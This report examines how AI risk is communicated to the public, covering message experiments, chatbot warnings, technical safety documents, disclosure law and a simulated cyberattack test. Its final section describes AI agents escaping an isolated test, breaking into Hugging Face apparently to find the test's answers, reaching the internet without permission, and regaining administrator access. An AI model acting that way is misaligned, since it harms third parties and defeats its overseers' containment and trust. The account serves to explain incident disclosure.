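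Officials can use what a developer tells them without first deciding what its motives are. If a company says its model can find flaws in banking software, independent testers can check the claim. Banks could then warn their customers based on the results, without asking them to trust the developer. Americans seem to favour this approach, as 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Testers can't check a forecast of extinction in the same way, so the speaker's judgement and motives matter much more.

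Developers will reach the public during an emergency whether or not people trust them. In a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, Gallup found that more than twice as many Americans had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person. Pew found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Many people would therefore ask a chatbot first about a cyberattack, if chatbots were still working. A chatbot with out-of-date information could send them to a water collection point that had already closed.

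## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Polls can show that people worry about AI, but not whether a leaflet or headline would change what they think or do. Researchers can test this with experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages. Since 2023, several teams have run such experiments with messages about AI, mostly measuring what people felt or believed a few minutes after reading.

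### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took this view and called such warnings "fearmongering narratives". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how experts assess extreme risks in public, disputes the editorial.

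*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. Such talk must have some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that effect must stop people from dealing with present harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the growing fear of catastrophe. More investment also needn't make anyone neglect present harms, since those harms damage companies' brands and so give companies a reason to fix them.

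Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, two with 3,000 people and one with 4,800. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in the May experiment. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

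The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent.

| Rating of present harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June, with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
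| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The main sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which was just short of significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

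The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because people rated each danger separately and could call both serious, whereas a legislature with limited time for AI has to choose. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Records of grants and parliamentary time would be better evidence on that.

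Someone writing a household leaflet is more concerned with individual readers than with legislatures. The experiments suggest that mentioning an extreme danger won't make people dismiss ordinary ones, although participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news coverage.

### Vivid stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes or a harmful chatbot. Some versions followed a single victim, while others described the same problem with statistics.

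Both kinds of story increased concern, but stories about one victim increased it by 0.06 points more, a tiny difference on any ordinary survey scale. People rated these stories as more vivid, and this statistically accounted for the difference, while how controllable the danger seemed did not. In Witte's model, a more vivid story would therefore increase the threat without increasing efficacy.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in the future, while the others were based on news reports. This suggests that people can picture a danger that hasn't happened, though a nerve agent would probably alarm readers whoever designed it.

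### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach and others, argues against it on the grounds that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These ideas come from general psychology, and the paper does not test whether they explain reactions to AI messages.

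The paper discusses one awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion with a story about nuclear war. It explains that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it also means that an extinction message can work if the audience has something to compare it with.

The researchers' own data come from an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, which asked them to choose the most and least compelling of four messages, and saw each message about three times on average. Respondents found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about extinction least compelling. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth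 of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other. It doesn't show whether a message persuades people or leads them to act. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which messages people chose over others. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the risk with politics. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also distort a theme's average, as when a message about an AI therapist significantly lowered the average for mental health.

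The paper also uses internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent scientists and executives warned about it, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits the argument, but people who search for a shocking story don't necessarily campaign afterward.

Research on AI use provides some support for concrete messages. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments with Chinese internet users. The risk of losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than risks to social welfare or conflicts between technology and ethics did. However, people who avoid a product may not want the government to regulate it.

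ControlAI keeps extinction at the centre of its campaigns, but its guide *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to begin with whatever the other person already cares about. They can compare AI with bridges or aircraft, which engineers have to show are safe, and then introduce longer-term risks with quotations from scientists and AI executives. Although the guide predates the Trippenbach paper, it gives a reason for going beyond everyday harms. ControlAI argues that preparations for losing control of AI will come too late if people wait for the danger to appear, just as engineers had to design the safety systems of nuclear reactors before switching them on.

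The two sides therefore agree on how to open a conversation but disagree about where it should lead. Trippenbach and his co-authors expect worry about jobs and children to create demand for policies that also reduce the most serious risks. That worry might instead lead to retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots, which would do little about loss of control. Their message test can't show which is more likely, because they did not ask people which policies they would then support.

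There is some evidence that extinction messages can change beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with larger increases among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. But the attendees had chosen to come, and their starting estimate was already very high. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, argues publicly that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiment is stronger evidence that such messages affect beliefs, though by a modest amount.

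### Warnings on chatbots

In an experiment with 500 American adults, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026) compared the standard notice that AI can make mistakes with fuller explanations. The control group saw only the standard notice, placed below sample health conversations. Before seeing the conversations, the other four groups read a series of cards, each with an example of a chatbot giving a poor answer. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce their answers.

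The cards reduced average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how chatbots work made no clear further difference. People who read the cards became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but their preference for chatbots as company when lonely did not clearly change.

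The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The cards may still have worked, since someone who learns that chatbots can make hard-to-spot mistakes might reasonably become less sure. A better test would measure whether the cards help people tell good answers from bad ones. People given cards also did more work than the control group, because they had to rate each card and write down their thoughts, so part of the effect on trust may come from that effort.

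A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective. But they were about as sure as the control group that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

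The study doesn't rule out a small benefit from the warnings. The researchers had decided beforehand that the smallest effect worth detecting was d = 0.15, and the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.2. One explanation they suggest for the lack of a clear benefit is that people accept a general warning but think it applies to others.

More specific warnings at the right moment might do better. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that marked passages where an answer seemed overconfident or flattering. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of AI's possible harms, but the way they used chatbots did not necessarily change noticeably. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

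Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot is trying to change someone's opinion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people stated their views, saw either a warning or nothing, and then talked with a chatbot designed to change their minds. The warning gave some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that people were harder to persuade if they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them. An argument about policy may be easier to discount than praise, which concerns how people see themselves and is pleasant to believe. These results are encouraging for advice about scam calls, where the caller also wants something, though neither experiment involved an urgent request for money.

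### Knowledge, memory and behaviour

Even studies of teaching materials often measure whether people liked them. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) tested an interactive map of the risks and benefits of 138 uses of facial recognition. They randomly assigned 140 Americans to use either the map or a dashboard like those that specialists use. Among map users, 53% said it helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32% of dashboard users. The map scored 68 out of 100 for usability, and the dashboard scored 50. Participants wrote emails asking policymakers to stop some uses and approve others, but were not tested on what they had learned.

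*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring knowledge, by using entropy to measure the variety of harms people could name. Entropy rises as answers spread more evenly over more categories. People who had read no story gave answers about as varied as an even split among 5 kinds of harm. The equivalent was about 8 kinds for people who read a story and 13 for those who also discussed one. Being able to name more harms could help a hospital choose safeguards, but a household needs to know what to do about one or two of them.

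A few studies measure what people remember. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79% of people who saw the notice about persuasion recalled it at the end of the survey. Almost 98% of people who saw an "AI" label recalled it, but 29% of people who saw no label also said they remembered one. Some people were evidently guessing, so a leaflet trial that only asked whether people remembered the leaflet would overstate how many had read it.

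The best evidence on retention comes from training people to spot fake faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) retested 342 participants five months after training. Their accuracy had changed little, and none of 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. This suggests that practice with examples can have a lasting effect, although a real decline would be easy to miss with the participants split among so many comparisons, and those who returned may have been more motivated than the rest. Judging still pictures is also different from doubting a relative's voice on the phone, and training on particular fakes may become less useful as the technology improves.

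Beliefs can also change with little change in private behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 parents, about half of whom read that AI tools might weaken children's mathematical skills. Those parents went from thinking that AI improved these skills to thinking, on average, that unrestricted use harmed them. Their demand for AI tools for their own children hardly changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. A parent might reasonably not want their child to give up a tool that other children keep using.

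### A trial of household advice

Leaflet writers must also decide who signs the leaflet, and whether to state a probability or mention that experts disagree. Experiments on these choices seem to be rare for AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts each read one of four passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Each writer made a different argument, so the study can't separate the messenger's effect from the message's, and the readers were all specialists. A simple test with the public would put a council's name on half the copies of a leaflet and an AI developer's on the rest.

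A larger gap is that none of these experiments gave households advice about an AI-enabled emergency and later checked whether they followed it. A trial could do this by randomly assigning each household to receive one of three leaflets or none.

| Group | Describes AI-enabled attacks and cloned voices | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | No | No |
| Advice only | No | Yes |
| Threat only | Yes | No |
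| Threat and advice | Yes | Yes |

The advice might be to ring callers back on a number the household already has, keep some cash, and know which radio station will carry official news. Comparing the "threat and advice" group with the "advice only" group would show whether mentioning AI helps. Peters, Ruiter and Kok wanted this kind of design for research on fear appeals.

The researchers would test people's knowledge after a week and again after six months, with questions such as what they would do if a grandchild rang asking for money. To measure behaviour, they could ask everyone at the start to agree to unannounced practice calls. Some calls would imitate fraudsters, and others should come from the household's real bank, because a leaflet that made people ignore genuine calls would do harm too. Visitors could also check supplies in a sample of homes, since many people in the Cabinet Office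 survey were wrong about how much water they had. Agreeing to the calls would probably make everyone more suspicious than usual, so the trial would be better at comparing leaflets than at predicting how many people would resist a real fraud.

For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

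Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who check a suspicious caller. If a leaflet raised that share from 30% to 35%, the trial would need about 1,370 people per group to detect the difference. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), an experiment with 1,112 Americans, between 70% and 77% of each group answered the follow-up. If a quarter of the households dropped out of this trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,830 per group, or 7,300 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that, but they used online questionnaires, which cost far less than practice calls and home visits.

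## How technical safety reports differ from public messages

A council writing leaflets for such a trial would find the most detailed facts about AI in technical documents, which developers and evaluators write mainly for governments, business customers and each other. A sentence that is accurate in one of these documents can still mislead people if the council copies it into a leaflet.

### The main documents and their readers

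NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says in *AI System Disclosures* that how a developer discloses information depends on who will read it. Some disclosures may go to the government in confidence.

A system card describes a model or product, how its developer tested it and which weaknesses remain. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a current example. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) suggests that the known weaknesses are the most useful part of a card for organisations adopting a system, because those organisations can then add their own controls. Meta has written 22 system cards for general users, but these mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people.

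A developer's safety framework defines capability thresholds in advance, along with the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites version 3.4, from July 2026. Since February 2026, the policy has also relied on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses how dangers and safeguards relate across its models.

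A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case template. The template's main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", on the grounds that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm.

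Independent testers also evaluate AI systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it released new cyberattack results in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the science as a whole rather than a single model.

| Document | Main readers | Decision it supports |
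|---|---|---|
| System card | Business customers, researchers, regulators | Whether to use a model, and with which controls |
| Safety framework | The developer's own staff, regulators | Which safeguards a model needs before release |
| Risk report | Executives, outside reviewers | Whether the overall risk is acceptable |
| Safety case | Safety engineers, executives, regulators | Whether to deploy a system or keep it running |
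| Independent evaluation | Governments, security agencies, developers | What to defend, repair or test next |
| International AI Safety Report | Ministers and officials | Which policies to consider |

The table doesn't include households, although AISI says the public, policymakers and industry leaders all need to understand how fast AI is developing. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release about the Trends Report, AISI's chief technology officer calls the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the pace of AI development. A reader might reasonably be impressed by the research without learning what to do in response.

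Readers also need to know who carried out a test and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without these details, a council can't tell how independent the evaluation was.

### How readable the documents are

Even a specialist may have trouble finding the same information in two developers' documents. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards, which are short descriptions published with a model. They counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings.

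The researchers also used AI models to score how complete the documentation was for 50 systems. Some frontier developers reached about 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, false statements that models present as fact, and child safety. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and a document that covers every topic could still be unreadable.

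The amount of detail varies too. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, one developer's tests for biological and similar dangers took up 16 pages of its system card, and another's took up three. The 16 pages are more useful to a scientist but probably harder for anyone else to use.

Studies of simpler documents suggest why. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant called the standard model card "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure what that engineer's client would need. The participant also thought "precision" and "recall", two measures of a model's accuracy, would confuse a lay reader.

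*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short card on the risks and benefits of AI uses with 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public. People with the card worked faster and produced better results than people with a full report. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones. However, the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, so a company selling a model might prefer the long one.

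None of this research shows how well the public would understand a frontier model's system card, which can run to more than 100 pages. Rewording a document can't add information it leaves out. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, rewrote technical descriptions so that policymakers could ask better questions. But they also discuss a safety problem involving LAION-400M, a public training dataset, that readers could not recognise because the model card gave too little information about the source of the data.

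### What the law makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card.

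Other information goes only to the authorities. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public-records law.

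The California legislature said it wanted to alert both policymakers and the public to serious risks. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and each developer must give people a way to contact the company. But the state's law doesn't require developers to tell people how to prepare for anything.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely repeats California's publication duties but sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services and, as in California, are exempt from disclosure.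 From 2028 the office must give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, and California requires a similar report from 2027. These yearly reports could help legislators improve the law, but they would come too late to help a family decide what to do during an incident.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Thousands of scam calls that each cost one family its savings would usually fall outside this definition. The laws therefore focus on the gravest dangers, while a leaflet is more useful against smaller ones such as these scams.

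The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most capable models have further safety obligations, and can show that they meet them by following a Code of Practice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the July 2025 Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

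Under the Code, developers send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

In China, developers must assess the safety of public-facing generative AI before release, but the assessments may stay private. Zhang and his co-authors note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results.

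### What each kind of writing is for

A technical report and a preparedness message can describe the same danger and share almost no sentences.

| Feature | Technical report | Preparedness message |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What can the model do, and are the safeguards adequate? | What could happen to me, and what should I do? |
| Unit of analysis | A model, a test or a safeguard | A household, a small firm or a local service |
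| Treatment of uncertainty | Test conditions, error ranges and disputed judgements | What officials don't know, and what to do in the meantime |
| Time frame | One version of a model on the day of the test | Before and during an emergency, ideally for years |
| Vocabulary | Technical terms with exact definitions | Everyday words, with a technical term only if people need it |
| Action requested | Approve, restrict, repair or test again | Store, learn, check or arrange something |
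| What is withheld | Trade secrets and details that could help attackers | The same details, and facts that wouldn't change what people do |
| How success is judged | Specialists can check the claims and make a sound decision | People understand the advice and can follow it when they need to |

Technical findings can change much faster than public messages. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its first report on the model and got stronger results. A leaflet based on the first results would have been out of date before most councils could print it.

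"Preparedness" has two meanings. Zhang and his co-authors use it for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the word in much the same way. Household advice is closer to the fire escape, because it helps people after prevention has failed.

### Why a threshold is not a warning level

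*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes OpenAI's High and Critical levels, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as internal triggers for stricter safety requirements. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its staff could tell from the label what safeguards the model needed. The label did not include the probability that someone would use the model to attack a water company, or any advice for that company's customers.

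Anthropic's label CB-1 refers to help with making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It is less likely than "Critical" to frighten people, but only because most wouldn't understand it.

Capability is just one of the things that determine how much harm occurs:

expected successful attacks = groups with access × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 100 criminal groups can use an older model, each tries one attack, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is one. A new model crosses a threshold because 1 attempt in 10 would succeed, but its developer's controls let only five groups use it. The expected number falls to 0.5, even though the new model has a more alarming label. If all 100 groups later gained access to another equally capable model, the expected number would rise to ten, but the restricted model's label would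 stay the same.

A single label can also cover different results. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi discusses the persuasion tests for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The findings differed between forms of output but came under one "medium risk" label, so someone who read only the label couldn't tell which use of the model had raised concern.

Mengesha criticises developers' safety policies more broadly for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting how organisations should respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. If it worked, officials writing household advice could tell people what help to expect. At present they would have to ask each organisation separately.

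### One test result in public language

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The model could therefore plan and carry out a long attack without a person directing each step. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

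The task was easier than a real attack because the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says the evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. But the results may understate what the model can do, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt and expected performance to improve with a higher limit.

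Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the model's success rate on this test precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from about 31% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

A public version might read:

> In a British government test, an AI system completed a simulated cyberattack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It started inside the network and faced no defences. The test does not show how likely a real attack is, but you can prepare for one by turning on automatic updates and keeping three days' drinking water and some cash at home.

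| Detail | Public version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was simulated | Kept | People could otherwise think that a real company was the victim |
| 6 of 10 attempts | Kept | "Can complete an attack" could mean once or every time |
| A small network, access already gained, no defences | Kept | These conditions made the task easier |
| The model's name, the 32 steps and the processing limit | Dropped | They don't change what a household should do |
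| The second simulation and GPT-5.5's results | Dropped | Households don't need to compare tests or models |
| The test doesn't show how likely a real attack is | Added | Readers could take 6 in 10 as a forecast |
| Updates, water and cash | Added | The technical report has no advice for households |

The added advice to store water and turn on automatic updates needs its own evidence, because AISI didn't test whether an AI system could cut off anyone's water. The reason for storing water comes from the National Risk Register's scenario of an attack on a water company. Automatic updates protect a family's own devices but not the water company's network. If a public message doesn't explain these links, readers could think AISI's test proved more than it did.

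A short leaflet could leave out the test, because the second sentence works without the first. The first sentence is more useful to someone who has seen the result in the news and wants to know what it means. A small firm might find the test conditions most useful, because they are a reminder to keep intruders out and watch for any who get in.

### How a true finding becomes false

An editor could shorten the first sentence by cutting phrases that each look minor. Without "starting inside the network", readers could think the model broke in by itself. Without "facing no defences", they could think the network was like any company's. Cutting "simulated" as well would turn the sentence into "AI attacks on company networks succeed 60% of the time", which AISI did not find.

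News reports handle these conditions differently. In April, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model had completed the 32-step attack for the first time. Its headline didn't mention a simulation, though the article did. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covered the May results and explained that the tests began after the model had gained access to the network. Many people see only headlines, so the most important condition should be in the same sentence as the finding.

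Samadi lists what a reader must be able to see when a test result becomes a public claim, including what the evaluators tested, what they compared it with, which safeguards were on and what remained uncertain. A two-sentence message can't fit all of these, but a writer could use the list to check whether leaving one out would make the message false.

Safety cases are even easier to oversimplify because their main claim sounds like a public assurance. Barrett and colleagues say that "unacceptable risk" needs a definition, such as more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion. They don't give values for X and Y, so someone still has to choose them. If a council told residents that a model posed "no unacceptable risk", it would be passing on that choice without saying who made it.

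The claim can also be less certain than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of the cyber safety case, with seven elements that all had to hold. If the elements are independent and people have equal confidence in each, then:

overall confidence = (confidence in each element)⁷

A reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in every element to be 95% confident overall. In an invented example from the paper, confidence in the individual elements ranges from 60% to 90%, and overall confidence is 17%. The researchers warn against treating such numbers as exact, partly because several independent lines of evidence could justify higher overall confidence. Still, the calculation shows why "the developer has proved its model is safe" would be a poor summary of a safety case.

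Barrett and colleagues write mainly for safety engineers and for the executives or regulators who decide whether to deploy a system. They mention the public only briefly, saying that the same precautions should apply, such as explaining technical terms in plain English and assuming that people may misunderstand them. For decision-makers, they suggest using pictures together with words and numbers. They accept that some readers will need a one-page safety case, provided it stays true to the full argument.

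They also recommend saying that a harm has a 10% chance of happening instead of a 90% chance of not happening, because the second version may encourage people to take risks. An official who only wants to inform people could give both figures.

Testing is the most useful part of their advice for a council. They recommend that a message's designers stay out of the feedback rounds to avoid biasing the results. An independent tester could show residents the two sentences about the AISI result and ask how likely an AI system is to break into their employer's network. If many answered "60%", the council would need to rewrite the message, even though both sentences were true.

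### What to leave out for safety

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A report on biological dangers might say that a model gave a novice useful help, but printing the model's instructions could help other novices cause harm. Similarly, a security agency can warn that a kind of software is vulnerable without publishing the code that breaks into it.

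California and New York let developers redact the documents they must publish if this is necessary to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they can't easily tell whether the developer's reason is good. Redactions for trade secrets protect the company's business rather than public safety.

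Redaction can also remove the conditions under which a finding holds. If AISI had withheld the fact that its test networks were undefended, readers would have thought the model more dangerous than the evidence showed. Publishing that fact is unlikely to help a criminal attack anyone. An editor should consider each detail separately rather than remove the whole description of a test because one part is sensitive.

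Preparedness messages usually avoid this problem because households, like the residents of Northmere, rarely need the hazardous details. Weaknesses that engineers haven't yet repaired are harder to handle. Naming a vulnerable bank could help customers move their money, but it could also show attackers where to look and start a rush of withdrawals.

Officials could wait for the repair if it will take a few hours and nobody seems to be exploiting the weakness. If attackers already know about it, secrecy protects customers much less. Even then, officials could leave out the technical details and say that they have done so:

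> We are not naming the faulty software because engineers are still repairing it. You do not need its name to protect yourself. If your card stops working, use cash or another card, and ring your bank only on the number printed on your card.

Admitting the omission won't satisfy everyone who distrusts officials, but people can judge the reason given, and journalists can ask about the promised repair later.

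## How the AI incidents of 2026 were disclosed to the public

Several times in 2026, AI developers had to tell outsiders what their systems had done during tests and training. The incidents caused far less harm than the nuclear accidents, but the disclosures can be judged by similar standards. People needed to hear about the incidents promptly, get an account that didn't change without explanation, and learn whether they had to do anything.

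### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test of their cyberattack skills and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said it was still checking whether customers' data was affected and did not know which AI model the attacker had used. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let programs into an account, and to review recent activity.

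Hugging Face's notice was close to what CDC recommends, because it was quick, admitted what was unknown and gave people something to do. Its one misleading guess was that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. In fact, a developer was testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI discovered its role partly by chance. According to its August technical report, an alarm on 19 July flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. That same day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

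OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly once it knew, but it could have known earlier. By 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

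OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face became clearer over time. Its first post (OpenAI, 2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which could suggest that the team had noticed the attack itself. The August report explains that the alarm concerned OpenAI's own systems and that nobody connected it to the attack until the following day. OpenAI dated its later additions, including one on 28 July about four accounts that the agents had used on other services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changing a claim silently would be a failure of public reporting, but that revisions like these are not.

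An accurate statement can also omit something readers would want to know. The 28 July update said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The August report added that on 19 July, agents running a model related to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The two statements are compatible, because the related model was not meant for release and did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. But readers reassured by the update would probably have found the 19 July incident relevant.

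OpenAI wrote its July post for people who defend computer systems. The post invited them to apply for access to OpenAI's models but did not say whether ChatGPT customers were affected. The August report said the activity had no impact on customer data. If OpenAI already knew this in July, it could have told millions of people in one sentence that they didn't need to do anything. Otherwise, it could have said it was checking.

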